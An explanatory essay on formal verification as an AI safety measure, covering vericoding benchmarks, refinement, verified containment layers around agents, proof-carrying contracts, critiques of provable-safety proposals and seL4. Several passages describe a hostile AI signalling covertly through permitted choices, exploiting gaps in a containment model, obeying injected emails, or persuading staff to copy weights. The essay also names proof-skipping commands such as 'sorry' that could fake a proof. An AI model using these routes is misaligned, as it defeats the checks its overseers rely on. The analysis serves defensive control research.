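Dafny works out the verification conditions and sends them to a solver. If the solver can't prove them, the designer adds hints such as loop invariants and decreasing measures. This is often less work than writing out a proof, but users normally have to trust the solver, whereas Lean's small kernel checks a complete proof.

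*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) compared these styles on thousands of small tasks. In one task, a program has to add two binary numbers, by any method the designer chooses. The version for Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust, has a contract that *requires* both inputs to contain only zeros and ones, and *ensures* that the output does too and that its value is the sum of theirs. The Lean version states the same condition as a theorem about the function and leaves the proof blank.

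Nine language models tried to write both the code and the proof. At least one succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus was harder partly because its proofs must handle machine arithmetic, including overflow, and that the models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics rather than programs. The three sets of tasks also differed, so the figures compare the languages only roughly. Still, the choice of language can probably make a large difference to whether a designer finds a proof.

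All three languages also have commands that skip a proof. In Lean, a programmer can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and in Verus "assume(false)" makes everything after it provable. Bursuc and colleagues rejected any answer that used these commands, and anyone who sets a proof requirement has to do the same.

People still have to read the specification. *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* (Hansen, 2026) argues that current tools are too hard to use and understand, and that working engineers need to know enough about correctness to tell whether the right thing has been proved. An AI designer can write the difficult code and proofs, but that doesn't help engineers judge the specification. A better language can help only up to a point. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) notes that whether a specification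 fits its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program.

### From specification to code in small steps

A designer can also start from the specification and turn it into code gradually. At each step, it proves that everything the new version can do is something that the previous version allowed. This relation is *refinement*, and a program developed this way is *correct by construction*. The purchasing agent could go through four versions:

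1. **Abstract specification.** The agent keeps a list of its purchases. When an offer arrives, it may decline, or it may buy the item if the total stays at or below B. The specification leaves this choice open.
2. **A fixed choice.** The agent buys every item it can afford. The first version already allowed each of these purchases, so the spending limit still holds.
3. **Simpler data.** A single number, *left*, replaces the list. The designer proves that left always equals B minus the total spent. If the price p is at most left, the agent buys the item and subtracts p from left. This test is equivalent to checking that the total plus p is at most B, and the subtraction keeps the equation true.
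4. **Machine arithmetic.** The agent stores B, left and each price in eight bits, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. It subtracts p only when p is at most left, so the result never falls below zero and always fits.

The last step would stop the earlier eight-bit agent, which overspent because its running total wrapped around to a small number. Its designer couldn't prove the refinement, because the whole-number program doesn't allow that wraparound.

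Engineers have used refinement for critical systems. In the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial developed, they start with an abstract description of a system and refine it until they can translate it directly into code, proving each step. Matra Transport used the method to write safety software for Line 14 of the Paris Métro, a driverless line that opened in 1998. The operating system kernel seL4 also has a refinement proof.

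Refinement needs more care when the designer is hostile, because the designer makes every choice that the specification leaves open. An agent that buys or declines certain items as a coded signal to another program is a valid refinement of the first version above. Splitting the work into small steps doesn't prevent this, so the people who write the specification have to restrict those choices.

### How Linux restricts kernel programs

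Linux already accepts only a restricted class of programs when users load eBPF code into the kernel. A part of the kernel called the verifier checks each program without requiring a proof. It follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the values that each register could hold. It rejects the program unless it can establish that every memory access is allowed and that the program will end. The verifier rejected all loops until 2019. Since then it has accepted a loop if it can follow every pass to the end within a fixed limit on the number of instructions it examines. Programs may call only approved kernel functions.

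People widely use eBPF to filter network traffic and monitor running systems, so programs can be very useful even under these restrictions. The verifier checks only narrow properties, though. It protects the kernel's memory and keeps programs from running forever, but it doesn't check that a network filter blocks the right traffic.

The verifier also has to do all the reasoning itself, which makes it large and complicated. Attackers have exploited bugs in it to take over the kernel. Combining a restricted language with a proof requirement could keep the checker small and make the proofs easier to find.

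Programmers sometimes have to rewrite safe programs before the verifier will accept them, as with the program whose two writes could never overflow an 800-byte buffer. Better rules would reduce this work but can't eliminate it, because Pérez-Acle proved that any sound set of checkable rules n bits long leaves out a safe program of about n bits. If the rules apply only up to a time limit, a checker can decide every case, but for some programs this takes about as long as running them for the whole limit.

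### Extracting code from a trained network

The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, which are huge arrays of numbers adjusted by training. Nobody designed these numbers to make proofs easy. Some researchers try to prove properties of networks as they are, but Tegmark and Omohundro would rather have AI rewrite what a network has learned as ordinary code.

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, compares this to human programmers, who can put a modest part of what they know into code, while cats can't put any. He conjectures that the share of its knowledge a network can put into code grows with its intelligence. If so, the approach would become more useful as AI becomes more capable. But the comparison doesn't establish the conjecture, because a more intelligent system may also learn more that is hard to write down.

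*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested a fully automatic form of extraction on small networks. The method, MIPS, trains a network on a task, simplifies it without reducing its accuracy, and then looks for patterns in its internal states. In one network that had learned to add binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which turned out to be the current output digit and the carry, as in addition by hand. MIPS then writes a table of how the bits change at each step, searches for a short formula that fits the table, and puts the formula into a Python program.

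MIPS produced a program with perfect test accuracy for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs from examples, solved 30 but missed 13 that MIPS solved. So extraction can recover real algorithms, at least from small networks. But all the tasks involved short lists of whole numbers, and Michaud and colleagues had left out any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. They also tested the programs but didn't prove them correct.

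In his talk, Tegmark also reported that the success rate for automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. This figure comes from Bursuc and colleagues, who gave language models the 782 tasks of DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, and it doesn't measure extraction from networks. Each task already includes the code and the specification, and the model only adds the hints that Dafny needs to complete the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) classes DafnyBench as "annotation completion", separately from benchmarks in which a model also writes the program.

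The two percentages also measure different things. The 68 percent is the share of tasks that a single model solved in 2024, while the 96 percent is the share that at least one of several models solved in 2025. The best single model in 2025 solved 89 percent, which is still a large improvement and suggests that AI could prove many small extracted programs correct once somebody has the code and a specification.

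For many skills, though, nobody has a specification. A proof can show that an extracted program adds two binary numbers correctly because addition has a precise definition. Nobody has a comparable definition of a good translation or a sensible business decision. A designer could extract code for such a skill and prove limited properties of it, such as that it never reads certain files, but could not prove that the code makes good decisions.

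## The case for proving the software around the agent

Even if nobody can prove that an agent makes good decisions, a decision has no effect until another program carries it out. When an AI decides to buy something, it outputs a request, and ordinary code sends the payment. Some researchers would prove properties of this ordinary code, called the containment layer, and assume that the agent may request anything.

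The agent can then be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof requirement applies only to the containment layer, whoever writes it. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) compare such a layer to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when operators lose control, whatever else has gone wrong. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also recommends formally verifying the infrastructure around AI agents, with the caveat that this can't eliminate every risk.

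### An agent that can request anything

Moon and Varshney study agentic frameworks, the programs that pass a language model's requests to tools and return the results. A framework of this kind accepts only requests of a fixed type, such as "read file f" or "call tool t". In Dafny, they represent the agent as a method with a return type but no body, much like this:

```
method NextAction() returns (action: Action)
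```

Dafny can't assume anything about the result except its type, so a proof has to work for every action the agent could return at each step. Programmers call this technique *havoc*. The proof covers an agent that makes mistakes, one that obeys a malicious email and one that has carefully planned an attack, because each can only return some sequence of those actions.

The property to prove is a *boundary policy*, a rule about the effects the layer may have on the outside world. Moon and Varshney write it as Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the layer's state before a step, a is the requested action, e is the resulting *boundary event*, such as a payment, and s′ is the state afterwards. If the layer refuses a request, it produces an event with no effect.

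Suppose the purchasing agent's only action is "pay p dollars to merchant m", and the policy is that its payments never total more than 100 dollars. A very simple layer can enforce this by storing the amount left and refusing any payment larger than that.

### The soundness theorem

The proof compares two formal models of the layer. Each is a *transition system*, with a set of states, an initial state, and a rule giving the events and next states that may follow each action. The abstract system describes safe behaviour in simple terms, while the concrete system describes how the layer works. Both receive the same actions, and each has its own version of the policy.

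The concrete system refines the abstract one if there is a relation between their states, and another between their events, that meet three conditions:

1. The two initial states are related.
2. Whenever the systems are in related states and the concrete system takes a step, the abstract system can take a step on the same action, such that the new states are related and so are the two events.
3. If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

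For the purchasing agent, the abstract system could record the total spent while the concrete system records the amount left. Their states are related if the two numbers add up to 100.

| Request | Event | Spent (abstract) | Left (concrete) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 100 |
| Pay 75 | Payment of 75 | 75 | 25 |
| Pay 30 | No effect | 75 | 25 |
| Pay 20 | Payment of 20 | 95 | 5 |

The theorem assumes that every step of the abstract system satisfies its policy, whatever actions it receives, and that the concrete system refines the abstract one. It follows that every step of the concrete system satisfies the concrete policy, whatever agent chooses the actions.

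The proof is by induction on the steps of any run of the concrete system with any agent. The concrete and abstract systems start in related states. If their states are related before the agent's next action moves the concrete system, the second condition implies that the abstract system can make a matching move that leaves them related again. Repeating this gives a run of the abstract system with the same actions. The first assumption covers every sequence of actions, so each abstract step satisfies the abstract policy. The third condition then implies that each concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

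This is a standard refinement argument, and it doesn't depend on how intelligent the agent is. But it covers only events in the formal model. To protect the real world, the layer also needs what Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*, which means that every external effect available to the agent passes through the layer and appears in the model as an event. An agent that can open its own network connection, or exploit a bug in the Python runtime, can act without producing any event. One way to meet much of this condition is to give the necessary passwords and keys only to the component that carries out actions. *Proof of Execution* (2026) infers from this arrangement that an agent's action record is complete. Moon and Varshney also recommend a sandbox underneath the layer to limit the damage from anything the model omits.

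They argue that the guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable, because the remaining assumptions are about ordinary code that people can audit and repair. This is true of the theorem but less clearly true of a deployed system. The running software may differ from its formal model whatever agent is inside, but a more capable agent is more likely to find the difference.

### What Moon and Varshney verified

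Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that runs an agent's work as a graph of connected steps. Its interface has four kinds of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only in its workspace, call only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. Dafny checked the proof and compiled the verified code to Python. When they ran the Python program on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. As far as they know, this was the first such proof for an agentic framework.

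Language models wrote much of the formal material. In a seven-phase pipeline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the source code, while Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification and the refinement proof and repaired the proof when Dafny rejected it. The step that derived the safety property had no access to the implementation, to keep the model from restating what the code did. Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two workflows, with and without this restriction. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny verified each path through a workflow in at most 2.5 seconds. Every final proof passed, but in one unrestricted run part of the policy was true only because the list it applied to was always empty.

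The trusted base doesn't include the agent, but it does include:

- the boundary policy;
- the relations between the two transition systems;
- effect exclusivity;
- the code that turns the agent's raw output into typed actions;
- Dafny's verifier and compiler.

A language model wrote the relations, so somebody has to review them. It may be easier to remove the need to trust the verifier. The AI agents in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* built verified checkers that removed the solver Z3 from the trusted base of Verus, a similar verifier, for the code they tested. The formal model also leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults.

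Even a short policy can be easy to misread. The PocketFlow theorem guarantees that the path of every file the agent reads starts with the path of its workspace. If the layer compares paths as plain text, "/work/../private" passes the check for the workspace "/work" but leads to a folder outside it. The theorem would then protect private files only if other code had already converted the paths to a standard form.

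The guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If one of the permitted actions is "run this shell command", the agent can do almost anything with it, and a policy about which actions it may take restricts it very little. Moon and Varshney regard this as a reason to design narrow interfaces. They say the next test of the method is larger frameworks with dozens of kinds of action. The method works on PocketFlow, a small layer, but many useful agents, such as those that write software, need much broader powers.

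### Harm through permitted actions

An agent can lie, manipulate people or waste money without breaking a boundary policy. A policy that restricts only which addresses an agent may message would still allow a fraudulent report to an approved address. The purchasing agent can spend its 100 dollars on things nobody wants. Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation out of scope because judging them requires interpreting the agent's words.

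They answer that the layer is a fail-safe for one class of harms, and that people should combine it with methods that work on the model itself, such as alignment training. They also argue that the failures with the worst consequences require the agent to cross the boundary. Examples include stealing a model's weights, making irreversible payments, deleting files and tampering with monitoring software.

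This answer is convincing when the agent has to carry out the harmful act itself, but weaker when a person can do it instead. An agent that persuades an employee to copy the weights resembles an oracle, because it has only sent permitted messages and the employee's actions don't pass through the layer.

### Certificates for single actions

PocketFlow's layer itself checks whether each action is allowed, so its policy can use only tests the layer can run. Other schemes attach evidence to each action, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed for physical actions.

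Two schemes from June 2026 differ in whether the agent must supply evidence that its actions are acceptable. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the agent proposes several actions at once without evidence. A trusted program simulates them and accepts the longest opening sequence that breaks no constraint and doesn't cost too much. If it accepts none, a trusted solver chooses the next action. One language model broke the constraints in 98 percent of trials when it controlled a battery directly, but no violations occurred under the scheme with that model, five others or deliberately hostile programs. In a power-plant scheduling task, using a language model's proposals was almost three times as fast on average as calling the solver at every step, at about 2 percent higher cost. The method needs an exact simulator and a solver that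 can always find a safe action, which people may have for a battery but not for an agent that sends emails. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026), the agent must instead attach a short cryptographic proof that its action satisfies a formal policy. The receiver can check the proof without repeating the agent's computation and, in some versions, without seeing its private data.

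Gabbay translates the policy into a polynomial that equals zero exactly when the policy is satisfied. An equation t = u becomes (t − u)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. For example, the policy "the amount is 20 or the approval code is 1" becomes (amount − 20)² × (code − 1)². If the amount is 35 and the code is 1, the result is 225 × 0 = 0, so the action passes. If the code is 0 instead, the result is 225 × 1 = 225, so the action fails. Gabbay leaves performance measurements to future work, and notes that a certificate doesn't show that the policy is the right one. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses a solver to check each action against rules that humans have written, but its guarantee similarly assumes a correct translation from ordinary language into formal terms, which remains an open research problem.

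### Proof-carrying contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies proof-carrying code to every tool call an agent makes. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools. With each call, it submits a proof that the call respects the contract. The Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and makes the call only if the proof is valid.

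The main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee.

The statement to prove, called the *obligation*, depends on a formal model of each tool. D(i, s, s′) means that state s′ may occur at some point during a call with input i that starts in state s. The model has to allow for delays, failures and changes that other people make in the meantime. Let C be the contract's constraints. The agent may see only part of the state, so it has to consider every state that satisfies C and matches what it can see while the contract is active. For each such state s, it must prove two things:

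- D(i, s, s′) is true for at least one s′.
- Every s′ for which D(i, s, s′) is true satisfies C.

The second condition covers everything the model allows to happen, including partway through the call. The first condition rules out calls the model doesn't cover, which would otherwise meet the second trivially.

The budget obligation is simple arithmetic. If the agent has already committed €900, it can prove that a €500 booking is within the limit, but no such proof exists for a €1,200 booking. A fixed rule, such as a cap of €600 per night, could also protect the budget, but it would reject one night at €900 followed by two at €500, although the total is only €1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, given the same models and visible information, any safe rule allows only calls whose obligations are true. Requiring proof of the obligation is therefore the least restrictive safe rule, provided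 the agent can find the proofs.

Finding a proof takes time, and the world may change in the meantime. The Airlock regularly runs a control step, in which it reads the current state and then either waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. The agent specifies how many of these steps its proof allows for, and must prove that the call will still be safe after any number up to that limit. If more steps pass, the request expires.

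If the agent can't supply a valid proof, its action isn't carried out. It gets an error message and can correct the proof or try something else. In an example session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating yet, so the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating, gets a 5, and gets the same recorded 5 when it asks again. Later, it receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to a different address, and again no proof exists. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the commission or the trick. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the visa is refused or the 30-day deadline arrives first, the family gets the €300 back.

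Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold at all times while a contract is active, for every agent. They assume that the proof checker is sound, that the models cover everything the tools can do, that the Airlock works as described, and that the agent has no other way to act. To extend the guarantee from the Airlock's records to the real world, they need two more assumptions. The records must remain a valid description of the world, and any world the records describe must be safe as long as the records satisfy the contract.

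Payments show why the records matter. Before the Airlock sends a payment instruction, it records the most that the merchant may charge. If the payment provider enforces that limit, charges can't exceed the recorded total, which the contract keeps within the budget. If the Airlock waited for receipts before recording charges, the agent could issue too many instructions before any charges appeared in the records. The family could still overspend, even though every proof was valid, if the provider allowed a fee above the limit.

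The definitions and proofs have been formalised in Lean, but Ciliberto and colleagues haven't measured whether agents can find the proofs in time to do useful work. They point out that a system that rejects every call would never break a contract, so any evaluation has to count completed tasks as well as violations.

They also accept that an agent can satisfy a contract and still do harm. A travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but not that their dates match. For judgments that nobody can write as a formula, the parties can appoint an expert, such as a language model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. A proof then shows only that the expert gave the hotel at least a 7, and somebody may have written the hotel's description to mislead it. A contract that suits everyone who signed it can also harm other people. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring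 extra approval or disclosure for some contracts, and leave institutions outside the system to decide which agreements to allow.

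## The case that proofs miss the dangers that matter

Critics of proof requirements think the most serious dangers from AI arise in parts of the world that nobody can model well enough. Similarly, a fee that the formal model leaves out can break the travel contract's budget.

Andrew Dickson made this case in 2024 against Tegmark and Omohundro's plan and a related proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that internal bugs would not make the onboard software fail. They proved nothing about the descent, or even about whether a faulty transistor might stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to software. By that estimate, about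 four in ten missions would still fail even with perfect software.

Unlike the hazards of a Mars mission, though, a hostile AI can choose where to attack. Perfect software would gain people much less than 20 percent if the AI could attack without going through software, and much more if every attack had to go through software.

### From the model to the machine

The philosopher James Fetzer pointed out in 1988 that all program verification proves theorems about a formal model, not about a physical machine. A proof can establish that a program adds 2 and 2 correctly on an ideal processor. But whether a particular chip does so depends on its wiring and power supply, and people can find out only by observing it.

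Dickson applies this to a DNA synthesiser that comes with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. The buyer has to know that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes, with no manufacturing defects or hidden backdoors. Checking this might require taking the machine apart, and anyone with that much access could also tamper with it. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can check even less, because a proof can't show which program is answering. Dickson concludes that proofs about deployed systems would need continuous physical inspections, which the leading AI companies would probably refuse.

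The objection is weaker when people run the design themselves. As with proof-carrying code, they can check the proof against the exact code they are about to run. They still have to assume that the hardware works correctly, but running an unproved program requires the same assumption, and every program that runs correctly on a chip adds some evidence for it. That evidence is less reassuring when the designer is hostile, because a hostile designer could look for instructions that trigger a rare fault.

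### What a model of the world would need

To prove that an agent won't cause physical harm, people would need precise rules for how the relevant part of the world behaves, a model of the threat, and accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson argues that all three are missing for most threats that worry AI safety researchers.

Self-driving cars show the limits of formal verification. Their engineers use it on the onboard models, but those models only approximate the road. Nobody sells a car with a proof that it will not crash, even though companies have spent millions of dollars on self-driving cars and lives depend on them.

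Returning to DNA, Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of two billion atoms, and they chose an unusually simple cell to make this possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ruling out misinformation may be harder still, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know in advance who will read an answer or what they will do with it.

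Even a perfect model needs data to start from. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain. This produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct the map by hand. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a similar objection to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which calls for a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI safe according to both. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs by searching for inputs that break a stated property, and describes formal verification as a useful part of a larger portfolio. But Hatfield-Dodds argues that the scheme only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds writes that proving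 synthesised DNA safe would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that physics does have a complete set of rules for everyday purposes. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary experience. They hold at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. Engineers have design rules for safe systems and formal models of fluids, materials and circuits based on this physics. Some researchers have begun to write such models in Lean.

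Other readers questioned whether complete laws of physics provide a usable model. One argued that a well-educated person who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure. Another defended Omohundro on the physics, but noted that supercomputers can work out the behaviour of only about two nuclear particles directly from the theory, while an oxygen nucleus has 16. In practice, engineers measure how materials behave and leave wide safety margins. People can put measured limits into a formal model and prove that a design stays within them, but the proof is only as reliable as the measurements, and an adversary may create conditions that nobody measured.

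A narrower property avoids much of this difficulty. One reader complained that Dickson had attacked the most ambitious version of the proposals, which also include synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. A synthesiser can check each order against a list of known sequences without simulating a human body. This is a fair reply, but it gives up the original promise to cover new pathogens. If an AI designs a virus that isn't on the list, the machine can make it without breaking its specification.

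Dickson also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles in time. He accepted that it would help people find proofs, but saw little sign that it would soon supply the models or the data. Human experts had already spent millions of hours on that work, and he expected that only an AI well beyond human level could finish it quickly, by which point it would be too late. His prediction that AI would help with proofs has held up well. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes that AI has made formal verification mainstream. Modelling is different because a computer can check whether a conclusion follows from a theory of biology, but testing the theory itself takes experiments. AI may speed up those experiments, and Dickson gives no strong reason to think this requires superintelligence.

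### Proving the target instead of the attacker

Some harms are hard to specify even when everything involved is software. One supporter of proof-carrying code gave Omohundro the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to an old database server on the internet. Each request is allowed, but together they trigger a bug that nobody knows about. To prove that the program will never do this, its author would need a formal description of every server it might contact, including the undiscovered bugs. Proving that the program itself resists attack is more manageable, because the author has its code and the proof can cover every possible input.

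This difference suggests proving things about the server. Omohundro said he wants infrastructure that is safe against AI attacks. Its software should have no security holes, its cryptography should resist mathematical attack, and its hardware should not leak signals. For each part, people would define a class of adversaries and prove that none of them can break a stated rule, such as keeping cryptographic keys secret, so nobody would have to predict what a hostile agent will try.

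Many dangerous plans do depend on software of this kind. An AI that wants to copy its weights to another computer, empty a bank account or switch off its monitoring will usually need a stolen key or unauthorised access. People can write down exactly who may read a key or log in to a machine. *AI Security Priorities* ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its research agenda, and argues that securing only the parts people can define formally would still give AI agents far fewer ways to exploit a system.

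The programs that run AI models are an obvious place to start using machine-checked proofs. They often process requests from several customers on the same chip, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another or cut off a service that many people depend on. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project to build such software with machine-checked guarantees. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds Keystone under a programme whose premise is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

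Omohundro accepts that this leaves serious gaps. People will keep using older systems that weren't designed for verification, and he expects the transition may involve great hardship and loss of life. An AI might also avoid the protected infrastructure altogether. One reader imagined it building its own factories underground or in space, and Omohundro called the problem of hidden AIs "potentially huge". His long-term designs require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the greatest risk comes before that exists. In the meantime, he suggests using sensor networks to search for hidden AIs. The sensors would provably transmit nothing unless they detected a specified situation, so rival parties might agree to allow them.

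Dickson and Omohundro agree more than their exchange suggests, since both want people to verify the code that runs power plants and water treatment works. They disagree mainly about how much of the danger has to pass through systems like these. Omohundro has the better argument on theft and intrusion, but it works less well for persuasion, which can also get around a containment layer. Omohundro does say that social mechanisms should resist manipulation, but a formal model of manipulation would need the theory of human minds that Dickson says nobody has.

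### Verified tools and general AI

Another proposal is to have AI write verified software tools and use them instead of a general-purpose AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes the tools but doesn't think they can replace work on the safety of general AI.

Competition is one reason proofs may miss important dangers. People can use explicit software wherever it works better than machine learning, but Hatfield-Dodds expects learned systems to remain better at some tasks. Somebody will use them for those tasks, and their risks will still need attention. Rewriting trained networks as ordinary code would avoid this problem, but so far it has worked only on very small networks, so Hatfield-Dodds's expectation is the safer assumption for now.

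The other reason is that people can easily turn a tool into an agent. Suppose a tool only answers questions and has a proof that it never acts on its own. A user writes a short program that asks the tool for a robot's best next action, sends the answer to the robot, reports the result to the tool and asks again. The tool's proof is still valid, because the user's program takes the actions. But the tool and the program together make an agent that nobody has proved anything about.

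Supporters of containment layers can reply that the user's program should send its commands through a verified layer. This layer would limit what the robot can do, but only if the user chooses to install it or can't avoid it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building the requirement into the hardware, so that the robot rejects any command without a proof. This would deal with the loop, but it would require replacing or controlling a great many machines.

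### Whether anyone can believe a program proof

The most famous attack on program verification is much older than these proposals. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that verification was "bound to fail" because it could not make people more confident in their programs.

The argument starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. The author of a proof explains it to colleagues at a blackboard, and later to referees and readers. If it survives, other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, find new proofs, generalise it and use it in other fields. Each of these steps is a chance to find a mistake. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Later, an American and a Japanese group reached contradictory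 results about the same object in topology. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group gave way only after a third group produced a new proof that supported the Americans.

De Millo and colleagues argued that program proofs go through no such process because they are too long and dull for anyone to read or discuss. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer can only take the result on faith or ignore it.

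A small proof checker addresses much of this objection. If both groups of topologists had written formal proofs from the same consistent axioms, the checker would have rejected at least one and identified the line that failed. People can then focus their scrutiny on the checker, which many can read and use on thousands of other proofs. Machine checking also doesn't depend on anyone finding the proof convincing, which helps when the designer is untrusted, since a hostile AI might be very good at persuading referees.

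The argument about social processes still applies to the specification. Mathematicians have read Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity for two centuries and found more than fifty proofs of it, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood what it states. Perhaps five people will ever read the specification of a particular company's purchasing agent, and a proof checker can't help them notice if they have misunderstood it.

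Computer scientists still disagree about the paper. Lipton (2019) recounts in *A Polemical Overreach* that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose it for a collection of 46 classic works, a colleague objected that its "polemical overreach" should keep it out. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, revisits the paper's objections now that AI can write both programs and proofs. According to Aktagon's 2026 summary of the essay, the objection that has held up least well is that fully automatic verification is out of reach. That was plausible in 1979, but AI tools are quickly making verification more automatic. For example, Igor Konnov recently used AI to help prove in Lean that the Ben-Or protocol, a method for computers to reach agreement when some of them fail, is safe.

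Several objections still hold, at least in part. People still turn informal wishes into formal specifications without verifying that step, although newer specification languages let them explore odd cases before they commit to a specification. Some systems are still too messy to specify completely. Nobody can write down everything a social network is supposed to do, but its engineers can specify that only the people an author has chosen may see a post. The strongest remaining objection, in Aktagon's account, is that reliability also depends on peer review, reuse of proven designs, economic trade-offs and several layers of defence. Verification replaces none of these, and most people who work on it agree.

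De Millo and colleagues also feared that the word "VERIFIED" would leave programmers unable to understand their programs and less willing to pay for other safeguards. The reassessment rejects this fear for assuming the worst about engineers and their tools. That rejection seems too quick when an AI writes everything. Gavran says verification is attracting new interest partly because people understand less of their programs when AI agents write them, and a proof doesn't restore that understanding. The scale has also grown, as Keles reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for one verification project, 50,000 times the length of the imaginary proof of 1979. Keles is very optimistic about the technique, but doesn't feel much more confident when a system is called "formally verified", because people use those words for many different guarantees.

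## What seL4 and CompCert cost and what they guarantee

The guarantee that a "formally verified" program offers depends on which theorem its makers proved and what they assumed. The two best-known examples are seL4, an operating system kernel, and CompCert, a C compiler. People have used, tested and attacked both for well over a decade, so there is good evidence about how much work the proofs took and where faults remained.

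seL4 is a microkernel, which does only the work that needs the processor's most privileged mode, such as keeping programs apart and passing messages between them. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. Its makers, mostly at the Australian research centre NICTA, completed the proof of its C code in 2009.

### From the specification to the C code

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe the kernel at three levels of detail and prove that each level refines the one above it. The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how the levels differ:

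1. The *abstract specification* picks any thread (a running program or part of one) that is ready, or else the idle thread. It leaves the choice open.
2. The *executable specification* goes through a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest and picks the first thread that is ready. A tool translated this level automatically from a prototype in the language Haskell.
3. The *C code* does the same with arrays and pointers, which makes it fast.

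The first level already allows every choice the second makes. But the queues duplicate information the kernel keeps in each thread's own record, so Klein and colleagues had to prove that the two agree after every kernel operation. They proved more than 150 such invariants.

The two refinement theorems together imply that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows. As long as the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, dereferences a null pointer or loops forever. User programs can't break these guarantees, because the formal model lets them change any memory they can access in any way. Moon and Varshney later treated AI agents in much the same way when they verified a containment layer.

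Klein and colleagues concede that the abstract specification may not describe what users expect. But it is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation, and its concepts are simpler.

### From the C code to the machine code

The 2009 theorem assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. Compilers have bugs, and kernel programmers deliberately break some rules of the C standard, so a compiler might give the code a different meaning from the one used in the proof.

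Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, removed the need to assume the compiler is correct by checking its output. One tool translates the machine code back into mathematical functions, using a detailed formal model of the Arm processor. Other tools then convert these functions and the C code into a common graph language. Two automatic solvers try to prove, one function at a time, that the machine code refines the C.

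With moderate compiler optimisation, the comparison worked for every function in the original proof except those that operate the hardware directly, which the proof already assumed correct. With the stronger optimisation people normally use, it worked for 214 of 266 functions at the time. People now have to trust the tool that compares the two versions instead of the whole compiler and linker.

### Integrity and confidentiality

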